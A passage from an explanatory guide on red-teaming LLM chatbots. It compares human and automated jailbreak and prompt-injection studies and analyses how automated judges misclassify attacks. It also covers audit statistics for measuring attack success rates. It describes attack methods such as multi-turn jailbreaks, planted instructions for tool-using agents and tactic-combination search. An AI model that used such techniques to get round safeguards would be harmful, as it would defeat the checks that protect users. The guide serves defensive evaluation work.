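The project also used GPT-3 to paraphrase the hand-written attacks without human help, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. When people labelled the paraphrases in the training set, they found an injury in only 21%, compared with 46% of the hand-written passages and 62% of those that people had edited with the tool. Some paraphrases probably contained no injury because the hand-written originals contained none. Still, many of the paraphrases that seemed to fool the classifier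 were harmless.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The target had 304 million parameters, and highlighting words required access to its internal calculations, which a bank using a commercial model wouldn't have. Current language models are also much better at paraphrasing than GPT-3 was. The timing comparison remains useful because it isolates how much a tool helps someone who is editing, which the persona study could not do.

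### People working without a generator

If people can improve a generator's attacks, they might also do better without the generator. Three large comparisons of human and automated attackers produced conflicting results on this, mostly because the humans and the machines worked under different conditions.

In the earliest study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers attacked four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model. They used the same 240 harmful requests from HarmBench against each version. Up to three people worked on a request, each for at most 30 minutes and without seeing the others' attempts. In the automated column, a request counts as a success if any of six published methods worked.

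| Defence | People | Six automated methods combined | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 min |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 min |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 min |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (from an earlier paper) | 16.5 min |

The difference is large, but it doesn't measure human skill alone. People could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes took more than one turn, whereas every automated method had to succeed in a single message. Li and colleagues left out one multi-turn automated method because its developers hadn't released the code. They warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison. The CYGNET figures are especially hard to compare because the automated tests may have given the model different instructions.

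Human and automated attacks also went through different checks, though the difference probably worked against the human attackers. Human reviewers first approved the human attackers' successes, and GPT-4o then rejected 6% to 12% of those, depending on the defence. For automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the replies and a person checked the ones it flagged. GPT-4o missed none of the real successes in the sample that Li and colleagues checked.

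The times in the table cover only successful attempts. Attacks on RR failed for 116 of the 240 requests. If one person spent the full 30 minutes on each of those, the average time per success would rise from about 14 minutes to 42, not counting second attempts and review. For DERTA, where attacks failed on far fewer requests, the same calculation gives about 17 minutes. A budget based on the published times would therefore be much too low for a well-defended target.

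CYGNET looked stronger than RR against automated attacks, but people broke it more often than RR. Even allowing for the different test conditions, a team that compared products using only automated attacks could choose the one that is weaker against people.

Li and colleagues also gave the same group, whose experience was in general red teaming, 43 technical biology questions to try on a model trained to forget that kind of knowledge. With no time limit per question and 240 hours in total, the group's success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated methods combined, but lower than its rate against any of the four defences above. Li and colleagues suspect that such attacks require specialist knowledge.

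### A prize competition against a stronger search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave automated attacks a better chance of succeeding. Attackers used *prompt injection* against AI agents with tools such as email and calendars, planting instructions in material the agent would read and hoping it would carry them out. For the automated attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote earlier attempts using the target's responses and a score from another model, for up to 800 queries.

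The human attacks came from an online competition with over 500 participants. The seven highest scorers shared $14,600, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned another $200. The participants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a model, a defence and a task.

At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But several hundred people usually tried each scenario, and the search ran only once on each. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success, three runs would succeed at least once in 97% of scenarios. The real gain would be smaller, because scenarios where the search fails once are probably harder than average, but Nasr and colleagues also expect repeated runs to help.

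Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the search did better than two of them. The third succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the search. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. A bank that hires one good red teamer would probably get results closer to these individual ones than to the 100%.

The results look different again when measured by success rate per submission. Against the MELON defence, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any model in the competition. Some systems had higher rates with a defence than without one. On one model, 28.8% of submissions worked without the Spotlighting defence and 43.7% worked with it. The defence may have backfired, but submission rates in an open contest also depend partly on who took part and how often they repeated themselves. A different mix of participants, or practice on similar challenges,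 could therefore also explain the gap.

The prizes also gave participants a reason to keep trimming attacks that already worked, because shorter attacks scored higher. Trimming may reveal which words matter, but it doesn't widen coverage, and anyone who wanted varied failures would need to award prizes for those instead. The result is also a year old, and newer models could probably run a stronger search than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

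### Data that may favour automation

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* reports the opposite result. Its data come from Crucible, a free platform where anyone can try security puzzles, such as getting a model to reveal a secret string. The paper counts each user's work on each puzzle as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases where they used any automation and 47.6% of those where they worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, though for some of these, only one or two users had solved the puzzle with automation.

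Users chose whether to automate. Those who wrote a program were probably more skilled or determined than the average visitor, and might have done better by hand as well. Differences in difficulty could instead make automation look less effective than it is, because people rarely automate a puzzle they can solve in a few minutes, so automated attempts may have been made on harder puzzles. Comparing attempts within each puzzle reduces the bias from difficulty but not the bias from users' skill or determination.

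The labels also depended partly on how many attempts people made. Under the initial rules, any session with more than 1,000 requests counted as automated and any with ten or fewer counted as manual. Someone who sent five messages out of curiosity and left was therefore recorded as a failed manual attacker. Later steps used a classifier and language models to examine timing and content, but the researchers acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

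Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. Across the platform, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently, a session of eight would succeed about 15% of the time, and a session of 472 almost always would. Real attempts are far from independent and the puzzles varied enormously in difficulty, but extra attempts alone could give automated sessions a large advantage. Most of that advantage depends on the attacker being able to send hundreds of messages unnoticed.

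The paper also reports that successful manual attacks were about 5.2 times as fast as automated ones, though its median times, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, imply a ratio of nearly eight. The gap is mostly due to people solving easy puzzles by hand.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The table sets out the main differences between the studies.

| | Li and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* |
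|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Harmful requests to a chat model | Planted instructions for an agent | Security puzzles |
| Human success | 51.7–87.9% of requests | 100% of scenarios together, 75% for the best individual | 47.6% of user–puzzle cases |
| Automated success | 8.3–68.3%, leaving out CYGNET | 69% | 69.5%, including mixed approaches |
| Human effort | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | Usually hundreds of people per scenario | One user, about 8 attempts per session |
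| Automated effort | Six methods at default settings | One run of up to 800 queries | One user, about 470 attempts per session |
| Incentive | Commissioned expert work | Cash prizes | Open platform, no required effort |

People did best where someone paid them to persist or where many of them tried, and worst where they could leave after a few messages. Automation did best where it had hundreds of attempts and a clear way to tell whether one had succeeded. On Crucible, software could confirm that a user had found the secret. It is harder for the bank to confirm that a reply gives subtle investment advice, so hundreds of extra attempts may just create more transcripts to read. The results will also depend on how capable the attacker model is compared with the target.

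None of the three studies compared both sides at the same total cost, the comparison a team would most want when deciding how to spend its budget. Li and colleagues estimated that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks they used. Their results still support keeping some expert time for targets where automation has stalled, because people succeeded on many requests where all six automated methods had failed.

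In the Crucible data, users who combined manual and automated sessions on the same puzzle solved 63.1% of 187 cases, compared with 76.9% of the 160 fully automated cases. Many of these users may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would leave the mixed group with harder cases, so the gap doesn't show that the manual work did harm. The researchers still recommend that people find promising directions and software explore the variations. In Deng and colleagues' study, software often proposed a direction and a participant developed it. Neither study randomly assigned people to an order, so a team would have to try both to find out which works better.

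## Checking which attacks really succeeded

A reviewer checking an apparent success needs to decide whether the attack was a valid test and whether the target's reply was a real failure. The crude judge that looks for the word "refund" can get either one wrong. It will flag the chatbot's answer to a customer who only asks about the refund policy, though that message wasn't a valid test. It will also flag a refusal when a message claims that a branch employee has approved a refund, even though the chatbot passed a valid test.

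The two mistakes need different corrections. The bank should remove the policy question from the attack success rate altogether, but keep the branch-employee message as a failed attack. Both corrections reduce the number of successes, so reviewing verdicts usually lowers the reported rate, whereas selecting candidates for likely success raises it. A published rate may reflect both effects, and readers can't tell from the number alone how large each one is.

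### Machine-made attacks that people rejected

The validity problem is older than chatbots. Around 2020, many automated attacks on text classifiers swapped words for near-synonyms until the classifier changed its answer. Such an attack is valid only if the text keeps its meaning. In one case, a program changed a film review's "riveting" to "baffling" and its "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". The classifier then labelled the review negative, as most readers probably would.

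*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) asked people whether two of these programs preserved the meaning of the text they changed. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, where 4 meant "agree". The researchers then used further surveys to find how similar the words and sentences had to be for people to generally agree that the meaning was preserved. When they reran one of the programs, TextFooler, with these stricter thresholds and a grammar checker, its success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. On the same 9,595 film reviews, it produced 825 successful attacks instead of 7,382.

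Software decided which attacks to reject in that experiment, using thresholds that people had helped set, so the results don't show how many of the original attacks people would have rejected. The thresholds may also have blocked some valid attacks.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, come closer to counting the attacks that really succeeded. They ran automated attacks on five language tasks and filtered the results, first with software and then by hand. Five crowdworkers labelled each attack that passed the software filter. An attack passed this second check if at least four of them chose the same label and that label matched the original. The table gives averages over eight attack methods.

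| Task | Success rate before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 63.5% | 6.5% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (mixed genres) | 65.5% | 3.8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (news and Wikipedia) | 71.4% | 6.9% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 64.3% | 3.9% |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 42.3% | 2.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the attacks changed the meaning or misled people too. But the paper's breakdown shows that software removed 60% to 80% of the attacks, either for changing too many words or for failing to fool two other models, even though an attack that fools only one model can still be valid. People rejected 30% to 40% of the attacks they saw because they couldn't agree on a label, and another 20% to 30% because the correct label had changed. In total, they rejected between 44% and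 70%, depending on whether the second range refers to all the attacks they saw or only to those left after the first cut.

At that rejection rate, human review alone would have cut the average success rate from 61% to between 18% and 34%, rather than to 5%. This range is probably too high, since the software had already removed many of the worst attacks.

Language models write more fluently than word-swapping programs, so garbled text is a smaller problem now, but attacks that don't ask for anything forbidden are still common. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from a large jailbreak study and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one that would clearly break the policy if answered, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly harmless. The jailbreak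 study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those "successes" may have been appropriate answers. Someone could have checked all 160 prompts before the run in 80 minutes, at 30 seconds each.

### How often judges are wrong

A judge can look accurate and still produce many false alarms. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. One dataset has 330 replies that weren't outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, classified 85.5% of these replies correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 77.9%. The JailbreakBench judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that were real successes, was only 64.7%. Its scores imply that it flagged 85 replies,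 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes.

Because the misses partly cancelled the false alarms, the resulting ASR was 25.8% instead of 22.1%, which is not a terrible error. But the bank would still have 30 bogus failures to investigate and 18 real ones it didn't know about.

JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, was the best of the six. It correctly judged 95.2% of these replies and 92.3% of the 400 in the other dataset, which includes refusals. The team behind JADES also built the 400-reply dataset, so the 95.2% result is more reassuring.

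Judges can also miss most real failures. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested one specially trained classifier and three general-purpose language models on 596 human-labelled replies. The classifier had a *recall* of 0.974, meaning it caught 97.4% of the real failures, and a precision of 0.835. The language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. For every 100 real failures, the classifier would flag about 117 replies, while the language model with the lowest recall would flag six or seven. The classifier may have had an advantage because the replies came from the set its developers had used to validate it.

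The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used five attack methods on four open models. A version of the StrongREJECT judge scored the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. They found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of these flags were correct. (The paper prints 78% beside the harmful count, but it also says that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

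The comparison included only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it left out the easy refusals that make up most of a run. It therefore doesn't show that judges are useless on a typical run, and it can't show how many failures StrongREJECT missed.

In Mu's comparison, StrongREJECT was right about 89.5% of the 400 replies. That test used a different version, in which a newer language model applies a written rubric, and a different mix of replies. The mix alone can greatly change how often a judge's flags are correct. For example, a judge might catch 90% of real failures and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable replies. If half of all replies are failures, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are failures, that share drops to 15%.

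Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. Suppose the bank's judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies, and the bank counts a goal as met if any of 100 attempts is flagged. If the errors are independent, a chatbot that gives only acceptable replies would still appear to fail on 87% of goals.

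### An audit of 200 replies

The bank can correct for its own judge's errors by having people check a sample of replies. Suppose it sends 2,000 messages and the judge flags 400 replies, for a raw ASR of 20%. People then check 100 of the flagged replies and 100 of the other 1,600, both chosen at random. They confirm 70 of the flags and find three failures that the judge missed. This suggests that about 280 of the 400 flagged replies and about 48 of the 1,600 unflagged ones are real failures, for a total of about 328 and a corrected ASR of about 16.4%.

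If $w$ is the share of replies that the judge flags, $a$ the share of sampled flags that people confirm, and $b$ the share of sampled unflagged replies that turn out to be failures, then

$$\widehat{\text{ASR}}=wa+(1-w)b=0.2\times0.70+0.8\times0.03=0.164.$$

With $n_1$ flagged and $n_0$ unflagged replies in the sample, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{w^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_1}+(1-w)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{n_0}}=0.032.$$

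The corrected rate is therefore 16.4%, give or take 3.2 percentage points, and the raw 20% lies just outside that range. This margin covers only the uncertainty from having people check 200 of the 2,000 replies. If the bank wants to estimate how often further messages from the same attacker model would succeed, the margin grows to about 3.4 points.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged replies, because each of the three missed failures found there represents 16 missed failures in total. An exact calculation gives a range of 10 to 136 missed failures. Checking another 100 unflagged replies would reduce the margin to about 2.6 points, compared with about 3.0 for another 100 flagged replies.

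The bank would report 14% if reviewers skipped the unflagged replies, which is tempting because reading 100 of them to find three failures is dull. Verdict review can also raise the rate. If ten of the 100 unflagged replies had been failures, the corrected figure would be 22%. In this example, review lowers the rate only if fewer than 7.5% of the unflagged replies are failures.

The bank can use the same sample to estimate how many attacks were invalid. Suppose that 12 of the 30 flags that people rejected came from messages that weren't valid tests, as did five of the 100 unflagged replies. Then about 128 of the 2,000 messages were invalid. The 328 failures are 16.4% of all messages but 17.5% of the valid ones, so the bank should say which figure it is giving.

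### Reusing an old audit

A team that tests every week will want to avoid repeating the audit each time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians developed for imperfect medical tests. It uses the judge's recall $q_1$ and its *specificity* $q_0$, the share of acceptable replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. If $\hat p$ is the raw rate, the corrected rate is

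$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

In the bank's audit, the judge caught about 280 of 328 failures, so its recall is 85%. It did not flag 1,552 of 1,672 acceptable replies, so its specificity is 93%. The formula again gives 16.4%, as expected, because it uses the same data.

The two methods give different answers when the bank applies an old audit to a new run. Suppose an update cuts the chatbot's true failure rate to 5%, and the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. The judge will flag about 11% of replies, and most of its flags will be false alarms. If the bank still assumes that 70% of flagged replies and 3% of unflagged replies are failures, it will report a failure rate of 10.4%, about twice the true rate. The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives the correct 5%.

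With this judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below about 33% and too low when it is above. Weak attacks will therefore tend to look more effective than they are, and well-defended targets less safe.

But recall and specificity can change too, especially with a new target. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail on half of all attacks, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable replies, but catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable replies. The first system will appear to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%. A similar problem arose in an earlier jailbreak study, where two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance but rarely made that error with other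 models. The type of attack also matters, because meaningless strings of characters can draw rambling replies that judges mistake for harmful ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) concludes that researchers should not, by default, use one set of human labels to correct the scores of several models, and need to justify doing so. It warns that when two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. A bank choosing between two chatbots should therefore audit the judge's scores for each one separately. Reusing an old audit is more defensible for weekly tests of the same chatbot, though a small new sample of human labels would show whether the judge's errors had changed.

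### Reviewers who see the machine's answer first

All of these corrections rely on the human labels being correct. That is doubtful if reviewers see the judge's verdict before labeling, as they do in many review tools, including Park and colleagues' system.

The best evidence comes from a different labelling task. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who made over 7,000 annotations. The workers chose which themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, applied to excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

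The suggestions didn't save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected them to. On the main dataset, people took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain some of the difference.

The suggestions changed the labels people chose. When people worked unaided, a majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed. When they could see GPT-4's proposals, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from four to 19.

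This made the model look much better, although its labels hadn't changed. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

Red-team verdicts may be less vulnerable to suggestion, because the bank's written policy settles many cases, whereas themes in a conversation are a matter of interpretation. Specialists may also resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. But suggestions probably have the most influence on verdicts about borderline replies, where human judgement is most useful.

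Seeing the judge's verdicts would affect the bank's audit even if it swayed reviewers only slightly. Suppose they confirmed 85 of the 100 flags instead of 70, and found one missed failure instead of three. The corrected rate would be 17.8%, and the judge's precision would appear to be 85%. The bank might then decide that its judge was good enough to use without further checks.

### Blind review by two people

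The obvious remedy is to hide which replies the judge flagged, which software can do by shuffling the 200 sampled replies together. It should also hide the judge's score and explanation, but show the whole conversation and the policy. Two people then label every reply separately, answering the question about validity before the one about failure. Once both have answered, the team can show them the judge's explanation as a second opinion and record any labels they change.

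Two reviewers make it possible to measure how clear the task is. Suppose that both call 63 of the 200 replies failures and both call 117 acceptable. One reviewer alone marks another 12 as failures, and the other alone marks another eight. They agree on 180 replies, or 90%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it. Given how often each reviewer says "failure", they would agree on about 53.6% of replies by chance, so

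$$\kappa=\frac{0.900-0.536}{1-0.536}\approx0.78.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when failures are rare. If only three replies in 100 are failures, a reviewer who marks everything as acceptable without reading it will agree with a careful colleague 97% of the time.

A third person, or a discussion, can settle the 20 disagreements. If ten of them turn out to be failures, the total is 73, the figure used in the audit. Several disagreements about the same kind of reply would suggest that the policy needs a clearer rule.

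High agreement between reviewers is much weaker evidence that their labels are correct if both saw the same machine verdict. In the community-conversation experiment, all five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, but 38% when the software had already highlighted them. A team that reported only the rise in agreement could mistake it for better labelling.

*SynChain* (2026), a paper on attacking AI agents that operate computers, includes a good example of a blind audit. The researchers sampled 100 recorded runs without regard to their outcomes. Reviewers saw the task, the log, the final response and any files the agent had made, but not the judge's verdict. They agreed with the judge on 96 runs (kappa = 0.91). All four disagreements were failed attacks that the judge had counted as successful.

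The paper also applies a statistical test to the four disagreements and finds no evidence of systematic error ($p=0.125$). But with only four disagreements, this test cannot produce a p-value below 0.125, so the result could not have been significant. All four errors inflated the success rate, so a larger audit would be worth doing before treating the judge as unbiased.

### What to report with a success rate

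A reader can't reconstruct any of this from a percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of ASR are often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. They also found that such mistakes usually can't be fixed later without very detailed records. The bank should therefore save every message, reply, verdict and human label, and publish at least the following details with its result.

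| Detail | The bank's entry | How much it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | All 2,000 messages sent, of which about 128 weren't valid tests | Counting only valid messages gives 17.5% |
| Selection | None, either before or after seeing replies | Dropping 1,000 failed messages afterwards would give 32.8% |
| Attempts | One per message | Counting any success in ten attempts could give up to 83% |
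| Judge | Model, version, instructions and threshold for a flag | The judge's raw rate was 20% |
| Audit | 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies, two blind reviewers, 90% agreement, kappa 0.78 | The corrected rate is 16.4%, plus or minus 3.2 points |

The entry on selection needs particular care, because choosing messages after seeing the replies can produce almost any success rate. Choosing them before seeing any replies still gives a fair measure of the chosen attacks.

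The checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also recommends stating which sources of uncertainty a margin covers. For the bank, that means stating that the 3.2-point margin covers only the uncertainty from sampling replies for human review. It doesn't include the chance that the chatbot would answer the same messages differently if they were sent again.

### Comparing attack methods and targets

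Two attack programs may have different success rates mainly because they use different rules for what counts as a success. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than that of an earlier program, GeneticAttack, which suggested that it was better at searching for word swaps. Morris and colleagues tested both search methods under the same rules for a valid attack. With TextFooler's lenient rules, its search succeeded 91.1% of the time and GeneticAttack's 95.0%. With stricter rules based on human judgement, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. So GeneticAttack had the better search, although it used more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's published rate was higher because its rules accepted worse attacks.

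Comparisons between targets can also be misleading if one of the targets was used to select the attacks. Suppose chatbots A and B would each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 messages, with 40 messages causing both to fail. The bank tests A first, saves the 100 messages that worked, and sends them to B. A's failure rate on this set is 100% and B's is 40%, although the two are equally vulnerable. If the bank had started with B, the ranking would be reversed.

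*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found this bias in practice. The researchers used 18 models to filter easy questions out of language tests, and examined two datasets that people had written to fool particular models. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for all models, but on the datasets written to fool a particular model, that model's score was disproportionately low.

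Requiring an attack to beat several models may reduce the bias. The attacks in *Adversarial GLUE* had to fool three targets based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues then tested other models on the finished set. ELECTRA, which had played no part in the selection, averaged 41.7, below the 50.2 of a newly trained RoBERTa, although it had been slightly ahead on the ordinary version of the tests. The selection therefore didn't make RoBERTa score worse than every outside model, but we can't measure how much it lowered RoBERTa's score without an unselected set of attacks.

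To rank the chatbots fairly, the bank could send both the same random sample of candidate attacks. If it needs harder attacks, it could choose them using other models and leave those models out of the ranking, as Zhang and colleagues did. It could also run a separate search against each chatbot with the same budget, which would measure how easily a determined attacker can break each one rather than how each responds to a fixed set of messages.

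The same bias affects before-and-after tests of a single chatbot. Suppose that, of the 328 messages that worked in the audited run, 200 work every time and 128 work half the time. If the bank changes nothing and sends them all again, only about 264 will succeed. A team that had installed a new safeguard between the two runs might credit it with a 20% reduction in successful attacks. The bank can avoid this error by sending the saved messages to the old and new versions at the same time and comparing the results.

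## Running the pipeline at scale

One person can label the 200 replies in the bank's audit in less than seven hours, at two minutes each. Generating the 2,000 messages behind that audit took little more than computer time, and the attacker model could just as easily write 50,000 next time. A bigger computing budget lets the bank generate more attacks, but it can review more replies only by adding reviewers or hours. AART's claim to reduce human effort is about writing attacks, so it doesn't address this limit on review.

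Published runs already generate attacks much faster than a person can review them. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a system from their security company, Dreadnode, that made 7,727 attempts on a Meta model in about three hours. At two minutes per exchange, a person would need about 258 hours to read them all.

### From 417 hours to 80

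Suppose the bank's attacker model writes 50,000 candidates. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 417 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work, to read them all before sending any.

The bank could instead use software to remove near-duplicates and send the remaining 20,000 messages to a test copy of the chatbot. The judge flags 2,000 replies. People spend two minutes on each flagged reply (67 hours) and on each of 400 randomly chosen unflagged replies (13 hours). This takes 80 hours in total, but each shortcut can miss something.

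Removing near-duplicates assumes that similar messages will get the same reply. If a weakness shows up in only one of five rewordings, and the software keeps one at random, the bank will miss it four times out of five. Sending a few hundred of the removed messages would show whether this is happening.

Sending everything means nobody checks scope or validity beforehand. Some invalid messages will turn up among the flagged replies, where each takes two minutes to reject instead of 30 seconds. Others will stay among the unflagged replies and make the success rate look lower than it is.

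Relying on the judge leaves 17,600 replies unread. Even if reviewers find no failures among the 400 they sample, the bank can be 95% confident only that the 18,000 unflagged replies contain fewer than about 135. Rare kinds of failure are especially easy to miss. If 20 of the unflagged replies contain investment advice, the sample has only a 36% chance of including even one.

The 80-hour estimate is also for one reviewer per reply, so two blind reviewers would need 160 hours in total. If the bank doubled the number of messages, it would have about 4,000 flags, which alone would take 133 hours to review. The sample of unflagged replies could stay at 400, because its precision depends almost entirely on its own size. A team that only needs a success rate can therefore keep its review time constant by sampling the flagged replies too, but review time will grow with the run if the team wants to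 find and fix every failure.

### Spending 20 hours of review

Now suppose the bank's staff have only 20 hours, enough for 600 of the 20,000 replies.

They could spend it all on a random audit of 300 flagged and 300 unflagged replies. If people confirm 70% of the flags and find failures in 3% of the unflagged replies, as before, the audit formula gives a success rate of 9.7%, plus or minus 1.8 points. This is the only option here that produces a trustworthy rate, but it finds new problems slowly because reviewers will read many examples of the same failure. If half of all the flagged replies are genuine refund promises, they will read about 150 of them.

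Clustering reduces this repetition. Software groups similar flagged exchanges, and a person reads one from each group. With 200 groups, this takes less than seven hours. But a group can mix real failures with false alarms. If 30% of a group's flags are wrong, a bank that reads only one exchange will dismiss the whole group 30% of the time. Reading three from each group cuts that to under 3% and takes the full 20 hours.

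The groups also need to be small enough for one member to represent the rest. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorted the requests behind 1,552 successful attacks into 14 groups, with themes such as fraud and mental health. These groups help summarize where a target is weak, but reviewing only one attack per group would leave 1,538 attacks unread.

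Reviewers can also read the replies with the least certain verdicts, such as those scoring close to the judge's threshold. This corrects many errors per hour if the judge's mistakes are concentrated there. But the crude judge that looks for "refund" gives "we'll put the money back" a confident zero, so reviewers would miss that error. Running a second judge of a different kind and reading the replies on which the two disagree would catch some of these errors, but not the ones both judges make.

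The bank could also reserve people for unfamiliar attacks and replies, where they may have the biggest advantage, and leave familiar refund tricks to the judge. In *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled humans still outperform Dreadnode's agent at highly contextual social engineering and in new areas with little attack history. The risk is that a familiar trick can become more harmful, for example after an update lets the chatbot pay refunds as well as promise them.

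A random sample should probably come first, because it can expose mistakes in the other three methods. The bank might use 200 of its 600 reviews for the random sample, 300 for clusters and 100 for unfamiliar cases. It should calculate the success rate from the random sample only.

### Letting software choose the attacks

Several systems save human time by having software do the selection. Zymet and colleagues at Capital One built one that chooses the instructions for the attacker model. It draws on a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. Each instruction combines a request with one or more tactics, and using two tactics per request allows more than 8 trillion combinations.

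In each round, the software draws 500 combinations at random. A small neural network estimates how likely each one is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The software then draws a random score for each combination from its estimated range and picks the one with the highest score. A combination with an uncertain estimate can therefore beat one with a better average, which keeps the system exploring. The attacker model uses the chosen combination to write an attack, the judge evaluates the reply, and the network learns from the result.

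Zymet and colleagues compared this with combining requests and tactics at random, using the same attacker model and judge. They ran 10,000 attacks for each row of the table. The "subtle" setting explores more than the "aggressive" setting, which concentrates on what has already worked. Higher similarity means that the successful attacks are more alike in meaning.

| Target | Selection | Successes | Distinct requests among them | Average similarity |
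|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random | 2,521 | 2,408 | 0.271 |
| | Subtle | 3,626 | 3,021 | 0.270 |
| | Aggressive | 5,673 | 2,613 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| | Subtle | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| | Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Random | 1,830 | 1,763 | 0.266 |
| | Subtle | 2,465 | 2,240 | 0.269 |
| | Aggressive | 5,579 | 1,900 | 0.353 |

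On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting found five times as many successful attacks as random selection but only 22% more distinct requests. The subtle setting found about a third as many successes as the aggressive one, but more distinct requests. At two minutes each, a person would need 150 hours to review the aggressive setting's successes and 52 hours to review the subtle setting's. A team short of reviewers might well prefer the subtle setting, unless it mainly wants varied tactics, because the aggressive setting's successes used about twice as many distinct tactics.

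People still decide which requests and tactics go into the collection, how much the system explores and which judge it learns from. The choice of judge matters more here than in a random run, because a system that learns from a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. With the crude "refund" judge, the system would soon favour messages that draw long, polite refusals containing that word. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have produced false positives and false negatives.

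Better selection also doesn't necessarily find more failures. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran one attack method with two fixed attacker models while swapping the judge that ranked the attempts. More capable judges were better at picking the most promising of 25 attempts, so the success rate of the top-ranked attempt rose, but the share of requests with at least one success among all 25 barely changed. A team that can send every attempt therefore gains little from a better selector.

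*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice among whole attack methods. The system records how often it has used each method or combination of methods, how often it worked and how many queries it took. For each new test, a language model looks up similar earlier cases and uses this record to choose an attack. A second agent reads research papers and programs new methods based on them.

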